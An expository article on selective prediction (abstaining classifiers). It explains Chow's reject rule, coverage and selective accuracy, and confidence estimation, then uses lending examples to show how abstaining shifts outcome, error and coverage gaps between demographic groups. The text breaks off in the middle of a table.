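# Abstaining from Uncertain Predictions: Effects on Accuracy and on Disparities Between Groups

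## Abstaining models and the measures of a gap between groups

Selective prediction allows a predictive model to decline to answer. A bank might have a model decide the clear loan applications and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970, and it is also called the reject option, selective classification, or abstention. If a model makes most of its mistakes on the cases where its confidence is lowest, leaving those cases out lowers the error rate on the rest.

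In *FairlyUncertain*, a benchmark of uncertainty estimates on standard fairness datasets, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) reported in their abstract that abstaining "reduces error but does not alleviate outcome imbalances between demographic groups".

That finding concerns one kind of imbalance. Two groups can also differ in how often the model is wrong about them and in how often it gives them no prediction, and a change that shrinks one of these differences can widen another. Whether abstaining reduces disparity therefore depends on which disparity is meant. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field, and abstention adds to the confusion because every older measure now has two versions.

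### Two thresholds

A classifier is a model that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. In the simplest setting there are two labels, 1 and 0, where 1 leads to the favourable decision (it might mean "would repay the loan"). Most classifiers first compute a score $p(x)$, an estimate of the probability that a case with features $x$ has the true label 1. A *decision threshold* $t$ then turns the score into a prediction: 1 if the score is above $t$, otherwise 0. Lenders can use credit scores this way. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. A lender that raises it refuses more people who would have repaid but approves fewer who would default.

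The *confidence threshold* is a separate cut-off, and it settles whether the model answers at all. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measure confidence in a two-way choice as

$$c(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label it has picked. The value is 0 when $\hat p$ is 0.5, about 0.42 when it is 0.7 and about 1.10 when it is 0.9. The model abstains whenever $c(x)$ falls below a chosen value $\tau$. With $t$ at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 0.42, scores above roughly 0.7 yield a 1, scores below roughly 0.3 yield a 0, and everything in between yields no answer.

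*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses entropy to decide when to abstain. With two labels, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the formula above. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses no confidence score and abstains when a statistical test rules out both possible answers, though it notes that most methods rely on confidence or a user-set threshold.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two ways to set $\tau$. The designer can assign penalties to errors and abstentions, as Chow did, or fix a target. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for an abstention. Answering then has an expected penalty of $1-\hat p$, so it is better than abstaining only when $\hat p$ is above 0.7. With a target, the designer either fixes the share of cases to answer and minimizes the error, or fixes a tolerable error and answers as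 many cases as that allows.

A confidence threshold is *group-blind* if the same $\tau$ applies to everyone. Thresholds are usually group-blind, often because group membership is not an input to the model. Jones and colleagues, for instance, use the group labels only afterwards, to check how each group fared.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

Two numbers describe an abstaining model as a whole. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases. Writing $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $Y$ for the true label,

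$$\text{coverage}=P(c(X)\ge\tau),\qquad \text{selective accuracy}=P(\hat Y=Y\mid c(X)\ge\tau).$$

At $\tau=0$ the model answers every case, which is called *full coverage*, and selective accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Adding the condition $G=g$ to either formula gives the value for group $g$. Many papers report selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines selective risk for any loss function as the average loss over the accepted cases.

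Neither number means much without the other. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes accuracy and coverage as competing goals, since a model can always buy accuracy by answering only its surest cases. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, give the limiting example: a system that throws out exactly its mistakes and a system that throws out its mistakes along with many correct answers both score 100% on what remains. (Readers who know conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of possible labels, will have met "coverage" in another sense, the chance that the set contains the true label. It is a different quantity.)

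A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 60 people would repay, and in group B 40 would. A group's *base rate* is the proportion of its members whose true label is positive, so the base rates here are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The table gives the model's predictions at full coverage and after it abstains on 10 people in A and 40 in B.

| | A, full coverage | A, answered | B, full coverage | B, answered |
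|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 48 | 45 | 28 | 24 |
| Repayers refused | 12 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Defaulters approved | 12 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Defaulters refused | 28 | 27 | 48 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 100 | 60 |

Coverage is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. Accuracy rises from 0.76 at full coverage to a selective accuracy of 0.80.

### The gaps

The *outcome gap* is the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable prediction:

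$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

At full coverage, the lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 0.20. Papers usually call this gap the statistical (or demographic) parity difference, and it is calculated without using the true labels.

The *outcome ratio*, or disparate impact ratio, is the ratio of the same two rates, $P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)\,/\,P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)$, where B is the disadvantaged group. Here it is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Fairlearn, the open-source toolkit documented in *Common fairness metrics*, always divides the lowest rate by the highest, so its ratio cannot exceed 1. Rosenblatt and Witter instead keep the order of the groups fixed, so their ratio exceeds 1 whenever the group in the numerator has the higher rate.

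Many papers treat a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair. That figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" of US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 is only initial evidence of discrimination. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the threshold has no validity outside that setting. The US employment regulator has also sent a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

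An *error gap* is a difference between groups in how often the model is wrong, and it depends on which mistakes one counts. The plainest version compares accuracy, $P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=B)$. For the lender that is 0.76 minus 0.76, no gap at all. But accuracy lumps wrongful refusals together with wrongful approvals. The true positive rate is the share of real repayers whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of real defaulters whom it approves. Hardt and colleagues say that a predictor satisfies *equalized odds* when both rates match across groups:

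$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A,\,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B,\,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

*Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition than equalized odds because it requires only the $y=1$ half, equal true positive rates. Fairlearn measures the equalized-odds gap as the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. The lender's true positive rates are 48/60 = 0.80 for group A and 28/40 = 0.70 for group B, and its false positive rates are 12/40 = 0.30 and 12/60 = 0.20. The equalized-odds gap and the equal-opportunity gap are therefore both 0.10, even though the model is equally accurate for the two groups. The lender wrongly refuses 12 repayers in each group, out of 60 in A and 40 in B.

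Base rates tie the outcome gap to the error gap. If a group has base rate $\pi$, its favourable-prediction rate is

$$\text{TPR}\times\pi+\text{FPR}\times(1-\pi),$$

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. A perfect model has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so it approves exactly the 60 repayers in A and the 40 in B. Every error gap is then zero, and the outcome gap is still 0.20.

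Hardt and colleagues strongly object to the outcome gap as a test of fairness, since requiring it to be closed would rule out the perfect predictor. They add that equal approval rates can conceal careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. However, the labels themselves may be wrong. Fairlearn's documentation gives the example of crime records, which can show higher rates in an area because the police patrol it more. A model with no error gap against such labels only reproduces the mismeasurement, so the outcome gap may be the better measure in those cases.

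The last measure exists only for models that abstain. The *coverage gap* is the difference between groups in how often the model answers:

$$P(c(X)\ge\tau\mid G=A)-P(c(X)\ge\tau\mid G=B).$$

For the lender, the coverage gap is 0.90 minus 0.60, or 0.30. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) instead defines the gap as pooled coverage minus the coverage of the group with the lowest coverage, which gives 0.75 minus 0.60, or 0.15. This version depends on group sizes. If B made up a tenth of the applicants instead of half, pooled coverage would be 0.87 and the gap would be 0.27, even with each group's coverage unchanged. Gaps reported in different papers are therefore not always comparable.

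### Answered cases or everyone

Once a model abstains, each rate has two possible denominators. One can divide by the people who got an answer, or by everyone in the group, with an abstention counting as neither an approval nor an error. The lender's figures come out like this:

| | Full coverage | Abstaining, answered cases only | Abstaining, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.30 |
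| Outcome gap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Outcome ratio | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.83 and 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.60 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Error rate, A and B | 0.24 and 0.24 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.18 and 0.12 |

Abstaining has halved the outcome gap and raised the ratio above 0.8 on the answered cases, but it has made both worse over everyone. Both columns describe the same model. A group's approval rate over everyone equals its approval rate on answered cases times its coverage (0.60 × 0.90 for A, 0.50 × 0.60 for B), so a coverage gap affects the whole-population figures but not the answered-only ones. The whole-population figures can also mislead, by making group B look better off. In the bottom row, B has fewer errors than A over everyone only because the model gives so many of B's members no answer.

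Most studies compute their measures from answered cases only. In 2015, Condessa and colleagues described accuracy on the non-rejected cases as "used extensively in the literature". Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that selective risk, the error rate on answered cases, was still the usual measure. They propose a "generalized risk" that divides undetected errors by all cases (0.15 for the lender, against a selective risk of 0.20). They recommend it for comparing methods across many thresholds, but accept selective risk for a system with one fixed threshold. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, restrict their parity condition to people for whom the classifier issues a prediction.

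Rosenblatt and Witter's formulas contain no term for abstention, so they don't show directly whether the denominator includes cases where the model abstains. However, their baseline that abstains at random keeps a steady error rate, which is possible only if the denominator counts just the cases the model answers. Their outcome gap is presumably calculated the same way.

The right denominator depends on the question. An auditor checking the model's decisions needs the rate among answered cases, while an applicant who wants to know the chance of automatic approval needs the rate among all applicants. Neither rate describes the final result after a loan officer has decided the remaining 50 cases.

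Abstaining also makes every gap harder to measure, because it removes data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small groups often flag differences that are essentially noise. The lender's answered-only outcome gap of 0.10 is calculated from 90 people in one group and 60 in the other, and its conventional 95% interval is about −0.06 to 0.26. Sahoo and colleagues guard against this by not reporting a group's error rate when the model has answered fewer than 25 of that group's cases.

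### Calibration and the sources of doubt

How well a confidence threshold works depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. In symbols, $P(Y=1\mid p(X)=s)=s$ for every score $s$. Calibration *within a group* is the same condition applied to each group separately, $P(Y=1\mid p(X)=s,\,G=g)=s$.

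A model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each group. Suppose equal numbers from A and B score 0.7, and 80% of those in A repay but only 60% of those in B. The model is calibrated overall at that score, but it underestimates repayment in A and overestimates it in B. A group-blind rule that answers at 0.7 and above would approve these applicants, and those approvals would be right 80% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. Even calibration within each group may not remove the error gap. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated in this way does not in general satisfy equalized odds.

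Rosenblatt and Witter use "calibrated" slightly differently. They call an uncertainty estimate calibrated when the variance it predicts equals the actual variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, that variance is $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and is 0.21 at both 0.3 and 0.7, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is but not which outcome is more likely.

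A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the outcome. For example, two applicants with identical files may have different outcomes because one loses a job. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too few similar cases in the training data. Rosenblatt and Witter illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a student whose exam results vary with unrecorded circumstances at home. Measuring that variation directly would require the student to sit the same exam many times, but most datasets hold only one outcome per person.

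Epistemic uncertainty is easier to detect. If models trained on different samples of the same data disagree about an applicant, there are too few data for a reliable prediction. If they all give another applicant a score near 0.5, the information in the file probably predicts the outcome little better than a coin toss. A confidence threshold on the score alone may send both applicants to the loan officer, even though they need different remedies. More records from people like the first applicant would make that prediction more reliable, but the prediction for the second would improve only if the lender collected a new kind of information.

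## Why abstaining raises accuracy, and when it does not

Sending a doubtful case to a loan officer takes time and money, so a lender needs a way to decide which cases are doubtful enough to send. Under Chow's rule, a correct prediction has a penalty of 0, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of $d$, and the lender abstains whenever the probability of the most likely label is below $1-d$.

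### Chow's rule

Take an applicant whose true chance of repaying is $p$. Approving costs $1-p$ on average, refusing costs $p$, and abstaining costs $d$ whatever the applicant would have done. If the model does answer, it should pick the likelier label, at an average cost of $1-\max(p,1-p)$. Abstaining is cheaper exactly when

$$1-\max(p,1-p)>d,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \max(p,1-p)<1-d.$$

The total cost is the sum of the costs for each applicant, and the choice for one applicant does not affect the cost for any other. A rule that picks the lowest-cost option for each applicant therefore has the lowest total cost of any rule using the same information.

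*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case $d=0.2$. The model predicts the positive label when $p$ is above 0.8, the negative label when $p$ is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It doesn't have to distinguish a $p$ of 0.88 from a $p$ of 0.96, since both lead to the same decision. With two labels, abstaining is pointless when $d$ is 0.5 or more, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time. Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, interprets $d$ as the largest chance of error the user will tolerate on a single case.

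Some designers set a target for coverage or error instead of a price. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that this leads to the same kind of solution. The model should answer the cases with the lowest chance of error first and stop when it reaches the limit, if necessary drawing lots among cases tied at the cut-off. Swapping two cases shows why. If a rule answers a case with a 40% chance of error and leaves out one with a 10% chance, exchanging them keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of mistakes. (Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the fixed-coverage version, but *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the best rule for it.)

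This assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose a model scores a set of applicants at 0.9, but only 60% of them would repay. With $d=0.2$, Chow's rule approves them all at an average loss of 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining.

### The arithmetic of dropping cases

Whatever rule picks the cases to drop, simple bookkeeping determines the new error rate. Let $e$ be the error rate at full coverage, $a$ the share of cases dropped, and $r$ the error rate among the dropped cases (the answers the model would have given). Out of $N$ cases, the model gets $eN$ wrong. Dropping $aN$ cases removes $arN$ of those errors, which leaves $(e-ar)N$ errors among $(1-a)N$ answers:

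$$e'=\frac{e-ar}{1-a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e-e'=\frac{a\,(r-e)}{1-a}.$$

The second form shows that the error rate falls only if $r$ is larger than $e$. For example, suppose a model makes 200 errors on 1,000 cases, and then drops 200 of the 1,000 cases.

| Errors among the 200 dropped | $r$ | Errors among the 800 answered | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 180 | 22.5% |
| 40 | 20% | 160 | 20% |
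| 90 | 45% | 110 | 13.75% |
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

On average, dropping cases at random leaves accuracy unchanged, as in the second row. The lender's accuracy rose in the earlier example because the model was wrong about 36% of the dropped applicants, compared with 24% of all applicants. The identity also holds within each group, so accuracy can fall for one group while it rises overall.

In the 13.75% row, the model was right about 110 of the 200 people it dropped, which is normal. If the model already picks the likelier label for everyone, each answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the expected error rate among the dropped cases, $r$, cannot exceed 50%. Dropping 200 of the 1,000 cases therefore cannot bring the expected error rate on the rest below 12.5%, however good the confidence score is.

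Each additional abstention also removes fewer mistakes on average as the threshold $d$ falls. Under Chow's rule, cases at the edge of the abstention zone have an error probability of $d$. Dropping ten more cases therefore removes about five mistakes when $d$ is close to 0.5, but only about one mistake, along with nine correct answers, when $d$ is 0.1. Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) that adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold from the abstention rates alone, without true labels. Like the rule itself, this relation holds only when the probabilities are right.

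### Estimating confidence

In practice nobody has the true probabilities, and a model has to estimate them. The commonest method for neural networks is the *softmax response*. A network ends with one raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest of these numbers is the confidence. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88. The method works on any trained network without extra computation, but Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* that confidence can be as high for mistakes as for correct predictions.

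Dropout is a training technique that switches off some of a network's units at random at each step, so that the network does not depend on only a few of them. *Monte Carlo dropout* continues this at prediction time and runs the same case through the network many times. The passes give slightly different probabilities. Their average is the estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

An *ensemble* does the same with separately trained networks, usually started from different random values. Pugnana and colleagues tested two ways to turn ten networks into one confidence score. One computes the entropy of the networks' outputs, treating disagreement as a sign of doubt. The other averages the ten softmax responses, which can hide disagreement. If one network gives 0.9 to "repays" and another gives 0.9 to "defaults", the average response is still 0.9.

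The last approach estimates $p$ directly and derives the doubt from a formula. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has standard deviation

$$\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

the square root of the variance that Rosenblatt and Witter work with. It shrinks steadily as $p$ moves away from one half, so it ranks cases exactly as the probability of the likelier label does. At a $p$ of 0.8 or 0.2 it is 0.4, and abstaining when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.4 is just Chow's rule with $d=0.2$. The formula covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has seen almost nobody like a given applicant may still output 0.95, and $\sigma$ will then be a reassuring 0.22. Ensembles and dropout have some chance of catching such a case.

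Other methods train the network to abstain, by adding an "abstain" label or a second output that predicts mistakes. Whatever the score, the designer usually sets the threshold on held-out data. To answer 80% of cases, the designer sets it at the confidence value that 20% of the held-out cases fall below. Pugnana and colleagues found that the share of cases answered was generally close to the target on new data from the same source.

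### Risk-coverage curves

A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage. To draw one, we sort the cases by the model's confidence, highest first, and record the error rate when the model answers only the first case, then the first two, and so on. Here is the calculation for five cases.

| Cases answered | Latest case | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all five |
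|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | right | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AURC, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes it as the average of the selective risks $R_k$ over the first $k$ cases:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k.$$

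The AURC for the five cases is about 0.197. It would be 0.13 if both mistakes were at the bottom of the ranking, so the *excess* AURC is 0.067. A third summary, the AUROC for errors, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, there are six ways to pair a correct answer with a mistake, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

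A model that makes fewer mistakes gets a lower raw AURC even if its ranking is no better, so *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses the excess version. Traub and colleagues object that the excess version still depends on overall accuracy, and that both versions give too much weight to confident mistakes. In the five-case example, a mistake on the case ranked first adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as a mistake on the case ranked last. They instead average their generalized risk, shown in the last column of the table. That average is 0.16 here, and a mistake on the first case adds five times as much to it as a mistake on the last. Switching to their measure changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the six datasets they tested.

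### How well models rank their own mistakes

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with a perfect ranking, which puts every correct answer ahead of every mistake. For a model with full-coverage accuracy $A$, the perfect ranking gives a selective accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to $A$, and of $A/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. At 80% coverage, the model with 200 errors in 1,000 could therefore reach 100% accuracy, but it reached 86.25% because it dropped only 90 of its errors. If the model already picks the likelier label for everyone, at least 12.5 of the 13.75 missing points are due to chance, and no ranking could recover them.

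Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources: noise in the outcome, a model too simple for the task, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and data that differ from the training data. They concede that the sources interact, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. For instance, a bigger model often both predicts and ranks better.

On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, they calibrated the networks' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant. The probabilities became more accurate, but the shortfall barely changed. An ensemble of five networks reduced it most. Rescaling hardly changes how the cases rank by confidence, and with two labels the ranking stays exactly the same. A lender that wants to answer 80% of applications will therefore answer the same ones with or without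 rescaling. Calibration does matter for a lender that sets its threshold by cost, because Chow's cut-off of $1-d$ makes sense only if a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, the second network did barely better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, it did considerably better than the softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but added little to the ensemble. They build on an existing theorem that a second model can beat the classifier's own confidence only if that confidence is miscalibrated for some identifiable set of cases, which might or might not coincide with a demographic group.

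Pugnana and colleagues ran the widest comparison to date, testing 18 methods on 44 datasets, 24 of tabular data and 20 of images. They divide a model's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common label, so lower is better and 1 means the model is no better than that guess.

| Method | Two labels, 99% coverage | Two labels, 70% coverage | More labels, 99% coverage | More labels, 70% coverage |
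|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average softmax | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Regression on the loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The first two methods gain considerable accuracy by abstaining on nearly a third of the cases. The third, which trains a separate model to predict the size of the classifier's error, gains almost none with two labels and none with more. The ensemble always ranked first overall, but at every coverage level at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it, including the plain softmax response, which uses one network instead of ten.

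Results from 2026 mostly suggest that abstaining raises accuracy. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which weights each mistake by its cost, found that the weighted error generally fell as coverage fell on all five datasets tested. *CropCop* (2026), a plant disease classifier with 120 categories, answered 94.88% of cases and was right on 99.81% of those. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a medical model that reads images, reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on one recognition task from its baseline's 0.2474 to 0.0126, though AURC cannot separate the effect of better ranking from that of fewer mistakes. On a counting task, the baseline got all 126 cases wrong, so its error stayed at 1 no matter which cases were dropped.

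Rabanser and Papernot tested two small open language models from Google on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 4-billion-parameter version answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, with an excess AURC of 0.107, and the 12-billion-parameter version answered 74.5% correctly, with an excess AURC of 0.082. They interpret this as the gap shrinking with capacity, but the improvement seems to come from accuracy alone. If $e$ is the error rate, a random ordering has an expected excess of $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$, which is 0.31 for the small model and 0.22 for the large one. The models' figures are 35% and 37% of those values, so the larger model ranked its mistakes no better than the smaller one. The same calculation on their second exam, ARC-Challenge, gives 35% for both.

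*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave reasoning models the chance to withdraw their answers. In all sixteen pairings of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on questions they had got right. This is equivalent to $r>e$, so abstaining would lower the error rate in every pairing if the models otherwise kept their first answers. But a confidence signal can be only slightly better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. On one set of hard questions, the AUROC was 0.52 at one checkpoint and 0.58 at another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) looked for signs of correctness in a model's internal activity and found a best AUROC of 0.59.

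Confidence is a poor guide to which questions have no right answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that answer confidence separates correct answers from the rest but barely separates wrong answers from attempts at unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions with problems such as false premises and missing details. Larger models did little better, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. The problem remained in 2026, after newer models had replaced those. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test with images, the best single-model method on one subset got 64.3% of the answerable questions right and abstained on only 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. Another method was worse than chance at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The paper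 attributes this to responses that varied from one wrong answer to another without giving a usable signal of doubt.

### Where abstaining fails

A confidence threshold can remove only the mistakes that fall below it. A compressed version of the *CropCop* classifier made 82 mistakes with confidence above 0.95, 18 of them above 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would have removed the other 64, along with every correct answer in the same range. If confident mistakes are common enough, $r$ can drop below $e$, and abstaining then lowers accuracy on the answered cases.

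Unfamiliar cases cause a different kind of failure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, for cases where the label is unclear, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike the training data. The softmax response suits ambiguity rejection, but its outputs must sum to 1 over the known labels, so one label may come out far ahead even when a case resembles nothing in the training data. Pugnana and colleagues tested this with images made of random pixels, which a good method should always reject. None of the 16 methods did so on all 20 image datasets, and on one set of tissue images most of them answered nearly every time. With a target coverage of 70%, the ensemble that used entropy still answered 14.8% of the random images on average, and the ensemble that averaged softmax responses answered 21.7%. Measuring disagreement worked better here, although averaging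 had done better on ordinary errors.

Milder changes than random pixels also cause problems. The more Rabanser and Papernot blurred and distorted photographs, the further selective accuracy fell below what a perfect ranking would give. The same happened with tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A lender that moves into a new region could have this problem without noticing, since its threshold would keep accepting confident predictions while their accuracy declined.

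Abstaining also lowers coverage, the share of cases a model answers. Pugnana and colleagues set each method to answer as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate below a tenth of the rate from always guessing the most common label. The best method answered 55.8% of cases on average, and the worst answered about 40 percentage points fewer. The worst error rates were nearly three times the target. Low coverage also makes the results unreliable. If a model answers 50 of 1,000 cases, one more mistake raises its error rate by two percentage points. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, found that withholding a moderate share of cases often helped, but that withholding a high share made results unstable in small or lopsided subsets.

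Finally, accuracy can rise because the model has stopped answering a class of cases that is hard to get right. Pugnana and colleagues studied seven datasets in which the rarer of two labels made up at most a quarter of cases. As coverage fell, nearly every method abstained disproportionately on cases with the rarer label. At 70% coverage, the rarer label's share of answered cases had fallen to less than half its original level for 11 of the 18 methods, and to 0.375 of that level for the worst. If one applicant in five defaults, a reduction that large would leave about one defaulter in every thirteen applicants who get an answer, and a model that approved all of them would be right more than 92% of the time.

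## How dropping uncertain cases changes approval rates

When a model abstains on some cases, its approval rate among the remaining cases can change. In the earlier lending example, the model approved 40% of group B at full coverage and 50% of those it still answered after abstaining, although none of its predictions changed. It abstained on 40 people and would have approved only 10 of them, so approvals made up a larger share of the remaining predictions.

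### The arithmetic of approval rates

The bookkeeping is the same as for error rates. Let $p$ be a group's approval rate at full coverage, $a$ the share of the group that the model drops, and $q$ the share of those dropped cases that it would have approved. After abstaining, the model still approves a share $p-aq$ of the group and still answers a share $1-a$, which gives a new approval rate of

$$p'=\frac{p-aq}{1-a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-p=\frac{a\,(p-q)}{1-a}.$$

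For group B this gives (0.40 − 0.40 × 0.25)/0.60 = 0.50. The approval rate rises if $q$ is below $p$, falls if $q$ is above $p$, and stays the same if they are equal. Dropping cases at random makes $q$ equal to $p$ on average, so on average it doesn't change any group's approval rate, even if the model drops far more people from one group than from another. The formula doesn't include the true labels, so abstaining can raise accuracy while moving approval rates in either direction.

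Unlike random dropping, a confidence threshold removes the scores nearest 0.5. If those are spread evenly on either side, about half of the dropped cases are approvals. Subtracting $q$ from both sides of the identity shows what happens then:

$$p'-q=\frac{p-q}{1-a}.$$

Dropping a share $a$ of a group's cases multiplies the distance between its approval rate and $q$, the approval rate among the dropped cases, by $1/(1-a)$. If $q$ is 0.5 and a fifth of each group is dropped, a 70% approval rate rises to 75% and a 30% rate falls to 25%, so the gap between the two groups grows from 40 points to 50.

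The same factor applies whenever two groups have equal $a$ and equal $q$, whatever the value of $q$:

$$p'_A-p'_B=\frac{p_A-p_B}{1-a}.$$

A model widens the outcome gap if it drops the same share of each group and the dropped cases have the same mix of approvals and refusals. The outcome ratio also gets worse unless $q$ is zero. Both groups lose the same number of approvals per 100 people, which is a larger proportion of the approvals in the group with the lower approval rate.

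The gap can shrink only if $a$ or $q$ differs between the groups. If $a$ is the same for both, the gap shrinks only when $q_A-q_B$ is larger than $p_A-p_B$, which means the groups' approval rates must differ more among the dropped cases than among all cases.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. At full coverage, the model approves 50% of A and 25% of B. The model then abstains on everyone whose prediction is uncertain. The table shows group A and three possible versions of group B.

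| | Confident approvals | Uncertain approvals | Uncertain refusals | Confident refusals | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| B, uncertain cases evenly split | 10 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 25% | 14.3% |
| B, a quarter of uncertain cases approved | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 25% | 25% |
| B, a sixth of uncertain cases approved | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 28.6% |

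The approval-rate gap starts at 25 points in every version. It widens to 35.7 points when B's uncertain cases are evenly split between approvals and denials, stays at 25 when a quarter of them are approvals, and narrows to 21.4 when a sixth are. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that abstention can amplify disparities, as it does in the evenly split version.

The bottom two rows differ only in ten members of B, whose refusals are uncertain in the last row and confident in the one above. The model approves the same 20 members of B in both rows, so B's rate is higher in the last row only because those ten are excluded from the denominator. Among all applicants, the approval rates are 40% for A and 20% for B in both rows.

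Whether B's approval rate rises or falls depends on how its scores are distributed near 0.5. If many of B's applicants have short credit histories and score just below 0.5, most of the dropped cases will be refusals and B's rate may rise. If B has few scores near 0.5 and they fall evenly on both sides, its rate will drop. This dependence would explain why Rosenblatt and Witter found that dropping uncertain cases had no reliable effect on the outcome gap and gave results comparable to dropping cases at random.

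The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Take a stricter lender that approves 40% of A and 20% of B:

| | Confident approvals | Uncertain approvals | Uncertain refusals | Confident refusals | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 28.6% |
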